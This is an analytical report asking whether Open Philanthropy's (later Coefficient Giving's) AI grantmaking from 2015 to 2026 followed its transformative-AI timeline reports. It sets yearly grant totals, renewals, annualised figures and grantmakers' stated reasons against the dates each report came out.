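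The $400 million covers more kinds of work but fewer of the grants within each kind, and the two totals are close partly because these differences offset each other. The $351 million is better for measuring growth because the funder published comparable figures for the years before and after. The $400 million is a reasonable rough estimate of everything the funder gave for AI in 2025, including governance.

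### Why the two series do not join

Extending the database series with the funder's own figures gives an apparent rise of 143%, from $69.1 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024, the year after Davidson's takeoff report. Nearly all of that rise comes from the change of definition, and spending under the AI label fell slightly.

The fieldbuilding grants are the main reason for the break, but the funder's totals may also include money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors provided about 15% of the funds for all causes in 2024 and around 20% in 2025. If the same shares applied to AI, Good Ventures' AI funding would have grown by 97% in 2025, compared with 109% for the total.

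Adding longtermist community growth grants to the earlier AI figures is one way to make them comparable with the newer total. This brings the 2022 figure to about $147 million, so the $168 million for 2024 would be a rise of only 14% over two years. That understates the growth if the newer total excludes governance and anything unrelated to AI. Removing the policy grants from 2022, and assuming that half of the community growth money concerned AI, lowers the 2022 figure to about $99 million and makes the rise about 70%. The half is a guess, since nobody has sorted those grants one by one. Either way, growth from 2022 to 2024 was much slower than the joined series suggests.

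The other way is to extend the old AI label's total beyond 2024. The low estimate below starts from the label's $65 million in 2024 and assumes that AI-labelled grants grew at the same rate as the funder's wider total. The high estimate for 2025 adds $19 million for governance to the $157 million for technical work. The $19 million is the difference between the label's $65 million and the $46 million for technical work in 2024. The high estimate for 2026 increases the 2025 figure at the same rate as the wider total.

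| Year | Grants under the old AI label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $74.6m | Sum of grants |
| 2023 | $69.1m | Sum of grants |
| 2024 | About $65m | Running count |
| 2025 | $135m to $175m | Estimate |
| 2026 | $390m to $500m | Estimate, if the wider total reaches $1bn |

The high figure for 2025 is the more realistic of the two. Technical grants grew 3.4 times that year, while everything else in the funder's total grew by only about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million. The AI label covered most of the technical work but little of the fieldbuilding. Even the high figure assumes governance spending did not change, so the true amount may be higher.

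The 2026 range is less certain because it depends on a forecast and on technical work keeping about the same share of the total as in 2025. The grants to Resolution and Redwood, both for technical research, suggest that this share has not fallen. An error of $10 million in the 2024 starting point would move the low estimate for 2026 by about $60 million.

Measured by the same definition each year, AI grants were roughly level from 2022 to 2024, grew two- to threefold in 2025, and were on course to nearly triple in 2026. The best estimate is a six- to eightfold rise from 2024 to 2026.

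## Setting the yearly totals against the report dates

Open Philanthropy's AI giving grew steeply in 2025 and 2026, well after the last long forecast came out. The earlier growth is harder to relate to the reports, because giving had already peaked twice before the first report appeared and rose again while the reports were coming out.

The table below uses the old AI label throughout, since the funder's own wider totals begin only in 2024.

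| Year | AI commitments | Reports made public | Largest commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2m | – | Future of Life Institute (August) |
| 2016 | $6.6m | Only Karnofsky's rough forecast (May) | Center for Human-Compatible AI, or CHAI (August) |
| 2017 | $36m to $46m | – | OpenAI (March) |
| 2018 | $1m to $11m | – | AI Fellowship |
| 2019 | $60m to $75m | – | CSET (January) |
| 2020 | $10m to $20m | Long-run growth (June); brain computation, biological anchors (September) | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
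| 2021 | $75m to $80m | Semi-informative priors (March); power-seeking AI (April); explosive growth (June) | CHAI (January); CSET (January and August) |
| 2022 | $74.6m | Cotra's update (August) | MIT (March); alignment projects (April); Redwood (August) |
| 2023 | $69.1m | Takeoff speeds (draft January, final June) | Epoch (April); RAND (October) |
| 2024 | About $65m | – | – |
| 2025 | $135m to $175m (estimate) | – | BlueDot Impact (outside the AI label) |
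| 2026 | $390m to $500m (estimate) | – | Resolution, Redwood, Epoch |

### Each rise in turn

The 2017 rise in spending came before every report. It consisted mostly of the OpenAI grant, which Open Philanthropy (2017) described as the start of a partnership. Under the agreement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Roodman's growth model came out 39 months after the grant. Cotra did not start her report on biological anchors until about May 2019, so the 2017 grantmakers could not have read a draft of it.

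The 2019 rise also preceded the reports, though by a smaller margin. Open Philanthropy awarded CSET its $55 million in January 2019, 17 months before the first report and about four months before Cotra began hers. A large grant usually took at least six months to investigate, so work on the CSET grant would have begun in 2018 at the latest. The long forecasts therefore did not persuade the funder to make its two biggest early commitments to AI.

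AI grant spending rose in 2021 and 2022, starting within months of the first reports. In January 2021, about four months after Cotra posted her biological anchors report, Open Philanthropy approved about $20 million for CHAI and CSET. If those grants took the usual six to nine months, staff began investigating them between April and July 2020, when colleagues were already commenting on Cotra's draft but outsiders had not seen it. The much larger CSET grant came in August 2021, 11 months after the report, so staff probably began investigating it after publication.

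The size of this rise depends on the starting year. The total grew about fivefold from 2020 to 2021, but 2020 was a low year between two high ones. The 2021 total was only about $10 million, or 15%, higher than the 2019 total. Given the uncertainty in both figures, the true increase since 2019 could be anything from zero to a third.

Cotra's August 2022 update, which moved her median for transformative AI ten years closer, had no visible effect on that year's total. AI grants came to about $59 million from January to August 2022, or $7.4 million a month, and about $13 million from September to December, or $3.3 million a month. Some slowdown is unsurprising after a spring that included two awards of over $13 million each, and four months is a short time for a funder to react.

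Spending also did not peak in 2023, the year of the takeoff report. April, three months after Davidson's draft appeared, was a busy month for grants, but the rest of the year was slower. Spending under the label stayed about level in 2024 as well.

The rise in spending in 2025 and 2026 came long after all the reports. By the start of 2025, two years had passed since the takeoff draft and more than four since biological anchors. The rise also began around the time that someone new took charge of the funder's AI and biosecurity grantmaking. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 update came from that person, who had taken over 18 months earlier, in about March 2025.

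Three events in 2022 make it hard to attribute later changes in AI grant spending to the forecast reports. The FTX-financed Future Fund gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety between February and August, then closed when FTX went bankrupt in November, and its recipients had to look for another funder. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and AI risk became a subject of ordinary political debate. The wealth of Tuna and Moskovitz, much of it in technology shares, fell sharply during 2022 before recovering. The first two events gave Open Philanthropy reasons to spend more on AI, and the third was a reason to spend less. All three happened within months of Cotra's update and Davidson's draft.

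### Renewals and new commitments in 2021

The 2021 rise is the only one that came soon after a report, so it matters what the money was for. If the funder would have had to consider a grant that year anyway, the grant is weak evidence that the funder was responding to the report.

CHAI's January 2021 grant is the clearest case, because its date was largely fixed in 2016, four years before any report. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The 2021 grant came seven months before that money was due to run out, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* describes it as a renewal.

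The size of the renewal was not fixed in the same way. After an update in April 2024, the grant was $11,955,246, again over five years (older counts have about $11 million). This raised CHAI's yearly income from the funder from $1.1 million to $2.4 million. Five more years at the old rate would have cost $5.6 million, so about $6.4 million was an expansion, meant for more research and student training. The expansion could reflect a change of mind about AI, or just CHAI's good work over the previous five years.

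CSET is harder to classify. It was an existing recipient, but both of its 2021 grants came while its first grant still had years to run, so the funder did not yet have to decide whether to renew it. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* gives the length of the $38.9 million August grant as three years. That added about $13 million a year on top of the $11 million a year CSET was already getting, more than doubling its yearly support.

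In 2021 Open Philanthropy made four grants totaling $9.42 million to Redwood Research, a new organisation it had not funded before. The Good Ventures entry lists only two grants, worth $8.79 million, but the difference is less than 1% of the year's total. Of the large commitments in 2021, the one to Redwood most resembles a new decision about AI safety. A year later Open Philanthropy gave Redwood another $10.7 million for 18 months.

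The smaller grants went mostly to recipients Open Philanthropy had funded before. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had received general support in 2020, received $2.5 million in December to build up its field. Percy Liang's group at Stanford received $1.5 million over three years, following support in 2017, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. The three AI grants that Good Ventures lists for September 2021 total less than $400,000.

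With $77.5 million as the total for 2021, the middle of its range, the money divides as follows:

| Kind of commitment | Amount | Share of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal at a date set by an earlier grant (CHAI) | $12.0m | 15% |
| Extra money for a recipient with years of support left (CSET) | $46.9m | 61% |
| Smaller grants to earlier recipients | $4.4m | 6% |
| New recipient (Redwood) | $9.4m | 12% |
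| Not classified | About $5m | 6% |

Excluding the CHAI renewal still leaves about $65 million for 2021, more than four times the 2020 total. If CSET's funding is also excluded, the 2021 total falls to under $20 million, hardly more than in 2020.

In the earlier peak years, by contrast, OpenAI and CSET were both first-time recipients when they got their large grants, so roughly three-quarters of the money in 2017 and four-fifths in 2019 went to organisations that the funder had never supported before. The largest new commitments relative to the budget therefore came before the reports. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a new programme has no earlier grants to renew.

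### Averages before and after September 2020

September 2020, the date of the biological anchors report, is the natural dividing line because that report is the forecast most directly about dates. The yearly totals can't be split at September, so this report counts 2020 with the earlier years. For years with only a range, the calculations use the midpoint: $41 million for 2017, $6 million for 2018, $67.5 million for 2019, $15 million for 2020 and $77.5 million for 2021. Together with the totals for 2015 and 2016, these add up to about $215 million.

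The average for 2015 to 2020, in millions of dollars, is:

(1.2 + 6.6 + 41 + 6 + 67.5 + 15) / 6 ≈ 22.9

and for 2021 to 2023:

(77.5 + 74.6 + 69.1) / 3 ≈ 73.7

That is a 3.2-fold rise, but it exaggerates the reports' apparent effect because the programme had barely started in the first two years. Excluding those years raises the earlier average to $32.4 million and reduces the rise to 2.3-fold.

A second calculation excludes the largest grant from each year. This leaves $12.5 million for 2019 (67.5 − 55) and $38.6 million for 2021 (77.5 − 38.9). The average for 2017 to 2020 falls to $8.9 million, and the average for 2021 to 2023 falls to $52.4 million. The rise is nearly sixfold, much larger than before, because the excluded grants made up most of the early totals but only about 30% of the later ones.

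A third calculation annualises the large OpenAI, CSET and CHAI grants, whose lengths are on record with one exception. These six grants account for $149 million of the $215 million committed up to 2021. The formula spreads them over their terms and counts everything else in the year of approval:

A(t) = C(t) − L(t) + Σ gᵢ / dᵢ

C(t) is the committed total for year t and L(t) is the part of it that comes from the six long grants. The sum covers every long grant running in year t, with g for its amount and d for its length in years. Each grant starts with a full year's share in the year of approval. For 2019:

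67.5 − 55 + (30/3 + 55/5 + 5.56/5) = 12.5 + 22.1 = 34.6

The exception is CSET's $8 million of January 2021, which the calculation spreads over the three years then left on the first CSET grant.

| Year | Committed | Without the largest grant | Annualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2m | $0 | $1.2m |
| 2016 | $6.6m | $1.0m | $2.2m |
| 2017 | $41m | $11m | $22.1m |
| 2018 | $6m | $4.8m | $17.1m |
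| 2019 | $67.5m | $12.5m | $34.6m |
| 2020 | $15m | $7.3m | $27.1m |
| 2021 | $77.5m | $38.6m | $47.7m |
| 2022 | $74.6m | $60.1m | $103.6m |
| 2023 | $69.1m | $58.6m | $98.1m |
| 2024 | $65m | – | $67.4m |
| Average, 2017 to 2020 | $32.4m | $8.9m | $25.2m |
| Average, 2021 to 2023 | $73.7m | $52.4m | $83.1m |

Annualising the grants nearly removes the 2020 trough, because CSET and CHAI were still spending earlier grants that year. It also reduces the increase between 2020 and 2021 from $62.5 million to about $21 million, and makes 2022 the year with the largest increase. Average annualised spending after September 2020 was 3.3 times its level in 2017 to 2020.

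The later annualised figures are the least certain. CSET expected its grants to last longer than their nominal terms. The title of its announcement, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *New Grant Agreement Boosts CSET Funding to More than $100 Million*, describes the funding as running through 2025. Spreading all of CSET's remaining funds evenly over 2021 to 2025 gives annualised figures of $37 million for 2021, $93 million for 2022, $88 million for 2023 and $83 million for 2024. Spending then rises by a factor of 2.9 from 2017 to 2020, and the fall after 2022 becomes gentle.

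The two largest grants of 2022, for MIT and the alignment projects, may also have covered several years. If both lasted three years, annualised spending in the main version would be about $85 million in 2022 and would peak at about $107 million in 2023, the year of the takeoff report. But that peak would come from decisions made in 2021 and 2022, so it could not be a response to the report.

### More grants, to more recipients

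The number of grants doesn't depend on how large each one is. Of the 107 AI grants that Grilo counted, about 20 date from the first half of 2022, which leaves roughly 87 for 2015 to 2021, or 12 a year. His count was probably too low, since the website later showed some 40 more AI grants than the lists contain. Even if all of those were made before 2022, the average would rise only to 18 a year, compared with 52 grants in 2022 and 61 in 2023.

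The number of grants at least tripled, while the committed total for 2022 and 2023 was no higher than in 2021. The early counts are not broken down by year after 2016, so the seven-year total would look the same whether the number of grants had climbed steadily since 2018 or jumped in 2022.

Nobody has published a count of first-time recipients. Compiling one would require checking every recipient against all earlier years, and any grant missing from the early records would make an old recipient look new. A partial count for 2022 includes three young organisations that received their first AI grants that year, the Center for AI Safety, Epoch and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. Together they received $8.6 million, or 12% of that year's total, the same share as Redwood's in 2021. Some of the $14.5 million for alignment projects must also have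 gone to new recipients, so the real share was higher.

The 47 AI grants in the filtered copy of the 2022 database went to about 35 recipients, several of them individuals. Funding that many also requires people who are ready to receive grants, and many of the organisations funded in 2022 did not exist two years earlier. Epoch and the Center for AI Safety could not have received general support in 2019, however urgent the funder thought AI was.

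### Lags and false dates

A rise in spending after September 2020 means little if spending rose as much after other dates. To check this, the table uses 1 January of each year from 2017 to 2023 as an invented report date and compares average yearly spending in the two years before it with the average in the two years after. Two-year averages suit this series because high and low years alternated early on.

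The same table can be used to test for a delayed response. January 2021 is the first new year after the biological anchors report, so it represents a response with no lag. January 2022 represents a lag of about 12 months, and January 2023 a lag of about 24 months. The other dates in the table are false dates.

| Supposed date | Committed | Without the largest grant | Annualised |
|---|---|---|---|
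| January 2017 (false) | +$20m (6.0×) | +$7m (16×) | +$18m (12×) |
| January 2018 (false) | +$13m (1.5×) | +$3m (1.4×) | +$14m (2.1×) |
| January 2019 (false) | +$18m (1.8×) | +$2m (1.3×) | +$11m (1.6×) |
| January 2020 (false) | +$10m (1.3×) | +$14m (2.7×) | +$12m (1.4×) |
| January 2021 (no lag) | +$35m (1.8×) | +$39m (5.0×) | +$45m (2.5×) |
| January 2022 (12 months) | +$26m (1.6×) | +$36m (2.6×) | +$63m (2.7×) |
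| January 2023 (24 months) | −$9m (0.9×) | – | +$7m (1.1×) |

Committed totals did not grow unusually fast around the reports. They grew by a factor of 1.8, the same as around an imaginary report date of January 2019, and less than the sixfold growth around January 2017. The increase in dollars was largest at the real date, but dollar increases tend to get larger as any budget grows. The uncertainty in the middle years does not change this comparison, because the possible values give a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 for January 2021 and 1.7 to 1.8 for January 2019.

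When each year's largest grant is removed, however, spending rises fivefold at January 2021, from about $10 million to about $49 million a year, while the false dates in 2018 and 2019 show almost no growth. The 16-fold rise at January 2017 starts from half a million dollars, so the ratio means little. January 2020 shows a moderate rise only because its later window includes 2021. The rise at January 2021 is the best evidence in the series that something changed around the time of the reports. Depending on the true totals for 2019 to 2021, it could be anywhere from about fourfold to five and a half-fold, but even the lowest value is well above the growth at the false dates in 2018 and 2019.

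The real dates also fit the annualised series better than most of the false ones do, and the largest increase comes at a lag of 12 months. If the reports influenced spending, a year's delay would be plausible given how long grants took to investigate. But it would be equally plausible if the funder had reacted to better AI systems, or if newly founded organisations had begun to apply. At a lag of 24 months, the committed total falls and the annualised total hardly changes.

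Two measures can be tested at all three lags and a third at two, which gives eight comparisons in which a rise could appear. The measure without the largest grants shows a fivefold increase with no lag, while committed totals show a decline at a 24-month lag. Both results are arithmetically correct, so someone could support either conclusion about whether the reports mattered by choosing which comparison to report.

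### How little ten yearly totals can establish

The series has ten yearly totals up to 2024, and several of those are estimates. A straight line through the committed totals for 2015 to 2020 rises by $6.2 million a year. Extended to 2022, the middle of the next three years, it gives:

22.9 + 4.5 × 6.2 ≈ 50.8

Open Philanthropy's AI grants averaged $73.7 million a year from 2021 to 2023, about $23 million above the trend from before the reports. But the early totals are so scattered that a 95% prediction range extends roughly $93 million on either side of the trend line, so even an excess four times as large would have been near the edge of that range. In 2024, four years after the biological anchors report, the trend line reached $63 million, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy spent on AI grants that year.

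The comparison with false dates has a similar weakness. Even if January 2021 were no different from the other six dates, it would have about one chance in seven, or 14%, of showing the largest rise, so no result from seven dates can pass the usual 5% threshold. The growth in 2025 and 2026 is larger than the earlier scatter could reasonably explain, but it came too late to help separate the effects of one report from another.

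The reports also came out too close together. All eight releases in the main sequence fall between June 2020 and June 2023, and the longest gap between them was 14 months. Someone who allows two years for a response can therefore match any increase between mid-2020 and mid-2025 to at least one report. A sharper test would need a few years without a recent forecast, followed by a single important one, and the record has no such period.

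If drafts of the reports influenced grants before publication, that influence could have begun at the start of 2020, or even in mid-2019, when Cotra began work. An earlier start does not obviously strengthen the case for influence, because 2020 had one of the lowest totals in the series. But it does weaken the argument that the January 2021 grants came too soon after publication for the reports to have affected them. The CSET grant of January 2019 came before even the earliest of these dates, so drafts could not plausibly have influenced it.

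The greatest difficulty is that nobody recorded what Open Philanthropy would have spent on AI without the reports. Its spending on other causes offers a rough comparison. In November 2021, it announced on its blog that it would give more to GiveWell's top charities, which work on problems such as malaria and have nothing to do with AI forecasts. That year's increase in AI grants was therefore part of a wider expansion, and at least some of it might have happened without the reports.

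Biosecurity offers a similar comparison for the latest rise. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants kept pace with its AI grants in 2025. In 2026, AI grants were on course to grow by a factor of 2.8 or more, and biosecurity grants by a factor of more than three if they continued at their pace up to early September. If AI forecasts alone explained the growth, AI grants should have grown faster than biosecurity grants. However, the two areas are not fully separate, because they share a leadership team and a funder that expects powerful AI soon may also worry more about its use in making biological weapons.

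The funder's outlook shortly before the increase is another clue to what it would otherwise have spent. Berger (2025) wrote in the March letter *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders needed to reach to give away their wealth in their lifetimes. By then, every forecast report had been public for at least 20 months. A reader would have expected slower growth in the main donor's spending, but AI commitments doubled that year.

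## What grantmakers said moved their spending

Open Philanthropy began its forecasting work partly to decide how to divide its money, and it avoided major growth in its giving while that work went on. But its leaders later attributed rises and stalls in AI spending mostly to the supply of good projects, the number of staff, the value of the donors' assets and the plans of other donors. They first cited nearer dates for transformative AI in 2025, and they attributed those dates to progress in AI itself.

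### What the forecasts were meant to decide

In spring 2019, Open Philanthropy was giving well over $100 million a year and did not want to give much more yet. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that it first had to think more clearly about which causes deserved the money, and was holding more in reserve in the meantime. He tentatively expected longtermist work, which includes AI, to receive large sums later, but thought it was less ready to use them than other causes.

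To get a clearer picture, he set up what he called "worldview investigations". Staff would identify debatable beliefs that the funder's priorities depended on, examine the arguments for and against them, and write these up so that outsiders could criticise them. His one example was the 2016 forecast of a real chance of transformative AI by 2036. He said that if the work changed either the funder's mind or its critics' minds, that would be a major benefit.

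A year later, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky thought it reasonably likely that the funder would recommend giving more than half of all its available capital to longtermist work. He called this research "crucial" both for dividing capital between longtermist and other causes and for choosing among the longtermist ones. By then the team had dropped its other questions about AI risk to work only on whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. Even that was harder than expected, because each report drew on several fields and the analysts could not become expert in any of them.

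These two statements are the best evidence that the forecasts affected spending. Karnofsky made them before the results were public, so he could not have fitted them to later spending. They also suggest that the forecasting project may have held spending down in 2019 and 2020, because a funder that waits for research before it expands will keep its budget level in the meantime. A search for increases would miss this effect.

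The wait applied to total giving and did not rule out large individual grants. Karnofsky counted the $55 million for CSET as the largest AI recommendation of 2018, although the database dates it January 2019. Open Philanthropy had therefore decided on that grant before the investigations got under way.

Open Philanthropy did not announce a larger AI budget after finishing the first reports. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed the work of Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson among reports relevant to "our future funding priorities", and said that Roodman's growth model might help inform them too. He also asked how quickly the funder should increase its giving, a question two of his staff, Peter Favaloro and Saarthak Gupta, had built a model to answer. The model estimated how fast opportunities get worse as a funder spends more in one year, how fast they disappear as the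 world improves, how quickly other donors will step in, and what the unspent money will earn. But it covered only "near-termist" causes such as global health, where it informed a decision to give $100 million to GiveWell's top charities. Neither Karnofsky nor Berger described an equivalent for AI in any annual review.

Cotra was working on one part of that problem. In *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, she said she was trying to estimate how much the "last long-termist dollar" could reduce existential risk. The last dollar is the least useful one the funder will spend before its money runs out. Its value can serve as the bar for grants, since a grant made today should do at least as much good. If transformative AI is closer, the bar should fall, because the funder has fewer years to spend the same money.

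One reader suggested that even moving the median date from 2050 to 2032 would hardly change what people chose to work on. Cotra disagreed, saying the change "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization". She added that the organisation was pursuing projects that could convince it of much shorter timelines than those in her report.

Her 2022 update moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. To see how large a response that might justify, imagine a funder in 2022 that wants to spend a fixed sum evenly before the median date. It now has 18 years instead of 28, so its yearly spending should rise by

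28 / 18 − 1 ≈ 56%

Open Philanthropy never said it followed such a rule, and the update gave only Cotra's personal view. AI grants fell slightly the next year, so if the update raised the budget, something else more than offset the increase.

### Projects, staff time and uncertain policies

In December 2020, three months after Cotra posted her biological anchors report, Muehlhauser gave different reasons for the level of spending on AI policy. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that yearly spending "fluctuates greatly" depending on how much time staff had and especially on which opportunities turned up.

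Muehlhauser's list of grants made at least partly for AI governance has 17 entries for 2020, compared with two for 2019 and seven for 2018. The governance grantmakers were therefore unusually busy in the year of the first reports, even though total AI grant spending was low. This may have been a response to the forecasts, since Muehlhauser had commented on a draft of Carlsmith's report, but he did not give that as a reason.

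He also described an obstacle that shorter timelines do nothing to remove. It was often unclear whether a policy would help or harm. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger from AI, or they might favour countries with lower safety standards. He illustrated the cost of this uncertainty with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. Now suppose that a third of the chance of doing nothing is really a chance of doing 100 units of harm:

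0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20

The expected benefit halves, and each unit costs $50,000. A forecast that AI is near makes good policy more urgent, but grantmakers who can't tell good policies from bad ones still have little to fund. Muehlhauser added that the funder had not yet settled on a threshold for its longtermist grants.

A shortage of staff time limited small technical grants. Cotra said in 2021 that grantmakers generally avoided assessing many early-career people, because each assessment took a lot of work and led to a small grant. They preferred larger grants, for example to a senior researcher who could train others, but there were few such researchers.

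In May 2022, Karnofsky and Berger announced a plan in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* to double the organisation's total giving that year and triple it by 2025. The plan covered every cause, and they did not tie it to the forecasts, which they listed separately as research. Total giving had already doubled in 2021, from over $200 million to over $400 million. Nearly all of that increase came from support for GiveWell's recommendations, which rose from $100 million to $300 million.

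The total for 2022 came to over $650 million, well short of double. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger 2023) attributes the change of plan to a fall in the stock market. It says that longtermist spending had been limited mainly by the size and number of good opportunities, and that it grew in 2022 because these fields had matured enough over the previous few years to use more money. Davidson's takeoff report had been public as a draft for four months when Berger's piece was published. The piece lists it among staff publications, alongside work on electricity shortages in Africa and schooling in Indonesia.

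His explanation is consistent with the grants, since many of the organisations Open Philanthropy funded in 2022 had not existed two years earlier. Forecasts still have an indirect role in this explanation, because the field had matured partly through Open Philanthropy paying to build it since 2015, which it did in part because it believed AI might arrive within 20 years.

### The fall in assets and the change of priorities

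The money available to Open Philanthropy fell by about half during 2022. Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that it had regained about half of that loss by March 2024, bringing it to about three quarters of its level at the end of 2021. Much of the swing came from shares in Meta, the parent company of Facebook.

With less money, Open Philanthropy had to choose more directly between causes. In late 2022 its staff began an internal review of how Tuna and Moskovitz should split their giving between global catastrophic risks, which include AI, and global health and wellbeing. Until then, roughly 70% had gone to health and wellbeing and 30% to catastrophic risks. The review favoured shifting the split towards catastrophic risks.

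Part of the argument was that a funder with less money has to raise its bar for making grants. Many health grants are only slightly above the bar, so even a small rise excludes a large number of them. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks vary much more in expected value, and the best are far enough above the bar to still qualify.

The loss of the Future Fund pointed the same way. Before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. The collapse cut its estimate of future money for the field by more than half. Where it has no better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the benefit of spending an amount F in a field grows with the logarithm of F. The benefit of one more dollar is then

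d(log F) / dF = 1 / F

so halving the money in a field doubles what the next dollar achieves.

The third consideration was the sudden public interest in AI after ChatGPT. New laws, international meetings and government safety institutes made policy work look more promising, while other philanthropists still gave little. Berger, the chief executive, wrote that continued rapid advances in what AI systems could do had also led him to expect AI to have more transformative effects. He added that some of his colleagues were less surprised because they had already assumed a high probability of such breakthroughs. That remark is the closest he came to crediting the forecasts, since staff who had believed them had less reason to change their minds in 2023.

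Open Philanthropy set a goal of roughly doubling its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it found enough good projects. Berger estimated that the number of projects that met the bar for funding had been growing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At 50% a year, that number would double in less than two years.

The extra money did not appear at once. Berger described the 2023 expansion as more about hiring than funding, which fits the flat AI grant totals for 2023 and 2024. He also mentioned a pause on new commitments to catastrophic risk work that ended early in 2023. The pause probably explains some of the slow grantmaking at the end of 2022, soon after Cotra's update.

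A level budget can mean that a cause has become a higher priority if the donors have become poorer. Open Philanthropy cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million in 2022 to a planned $100 million a year, while its AI grants barely fell. Belief in the forecasts may have helped protect the AI budget, but Berger's stated reasons are enough to explain why it barely fell.

Open Philanthropy adjusted its bar for grants more visibly in response to other donors than to AI timelines. It had helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's large promises made money seem plentiful. Berger admitted that this had lowered the funder's standards. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy raised its bar and later asked the owner to sell the building. The bar rose within months of Cotra moving her median forecast ten years closer, although shorter timelines alone would have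 lowered it.

While the internal review was under way, Open Philanthropy also held a public competition, the AI Worldviews Contest, which it announced on 10 March 2023. The name resembles that of its 2019 worldview investigations, which had also sought outside criticism. Open Philanthropy announced the winners on 29 September, but Berger did not mention the contest when he explained the new priorities six months later.

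### From forecasting to grantmaking

The forecasts could also have influenced spending through the people who worked on them. Cotra described this route in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in 2025. She said Karnofsky had "a lot of drive and demand" for working out timelines, takeoff speeds and the ways AI might take over. Under different leaders, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do the research. Karnofsky also oversaw the longtermist grants, so he could act on the forecasts without persuading anyone else.

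Her account of how colleagues chose technical grants makes this influence look weaker. She said that from 2015 to 2022, most decisions depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. A grantmaker can judge this without a view on whether transformative AI will come in 2035 or 2055.

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy for more than six years before she led a grant. She started when FTX collapsed and Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost promised funding, and she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. She then took an interest in the technical AI safety portfolio, which had no leader because everyone who had worked on it had left, some of them for FTX's foundation. She took charge of it in late 2023. AI grants had already reached their new level in 2021, so her leadership cannot explain that increase.

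If anything, she slowed the spending. She wanted to understand each line of research well enough to defend it against informed critics, and she told 80,000 Hours that this was in tension with making a large volume of grants. As a compromise, she handled renewals quickly in the usual way and put most of her effort into one call for proposals, for difficult tests of AI agents. That call led to $25 million in grants, and a companion call for other evidence about AI's effects led to another $2 million to $3 million. She conceded that someone could have funded twice as much across ten areas with less effort.

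Total spending under the AI label stayed flat in 2024, but there is good evidence that forecasting work changed the mix of grants. Tests of AI agents took up about half of that year's technical budget. Cotra wanted these tests because they would give early warning if agents were about to become very capable, which was close to the question she had studied as a forecaster.

Leadership changes also weakened the link between the forecasts and the budget. Karnofsky went on leave in March 2023 to work directly on AI safety and did not return to running the organisation. Cotra said the remaining leaders knew less about AI and came to want less of her kind of research. She found it hard to get her plans debated, had trouble hiring and managing people, and took four months off starting in September 2024.

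In 2025 Cotra came back as an adviser to Emily Oehlsen, who had overseen biosecurity since mid-2024 and took over the AI work that March. She spent most of the year helping Oehlsen understand what the organisation had funded, what it expected from AI and how those expectations should guide its strategy. This is the most direct link between the forecasts and the large increases, since Cotra, who wrote the main timeline report, was advising the person in charge of the grants as the budget doubled.

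But Cotra's 2025 advice may not have been based on her 2020 report. In the interview, she expected AI to outperform the best human experts at any task they can do remotely, probably by the early 2030s. This was far earlier than her 2020 median of 2050 for transformative AI, so she had revised much of the original forecast after years of new evidence.

### Catching up

In March 2025, Berger said that Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety research in 2024 had been "too slow" and that it was now catching up. He blamed difficulty in hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He also thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice that better AI systems were making the research more useful, because researchers could now test predicted dangers on real models instead of only reasoning about them. Open Philanthropy had failed to find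 an experienced outsider to lead the technical work, and Favaloro took over in late 2024. By March he was running an open call for proposals, through which he aimed to give away at least $40 million.

Berger had made a similar complaint about staffing a year earlier. He wrote that between 2019 and 2022, grantmaking on catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff had only doubled. If he was measuring money, the sevenfold figure depends heavily on the starting year. Open Philanthropy recommended about $650 million in 2022, including $350 million for GiveWell's recommendations, which leaves about $300 million for everything else. A seventh of that is $43 million, less than the CSET grant alone, so he must have left CSET out of 2019, as Karnofsky had done. With CSET included, spending grew about threefold at most, which is still faster than the staff grew.

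Open Philanthropy had published a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and its staff had later raised that chance, yet its chief executive still concluded that it had spent too little. This is strong evidence that the forecasts did not determine how fast it spent. When he looked back on its early foresight, he quoted Karnofsky's 2016 forecast and did not mention the later reports. However, he did treat shorter timelines as a possible reason for Good Ventures to spend faster.

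Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post most clearly links timelines to a larger budget. Its author, apparently Oehlsen, wrote that many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, possibly within a few years, and that her own timelines had shortened. She attributed this largely to rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of leading AI companies and her daily use of AI. She did not name any of the forecast reports.

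Oehlsen also thought most of the work was worth doing even if transformative AI was a long way off, so her timelines explain the hurry better than they explain the choice of projects. A team that Claire Zabel set up in 2025 plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams plan for a range of possible dates.

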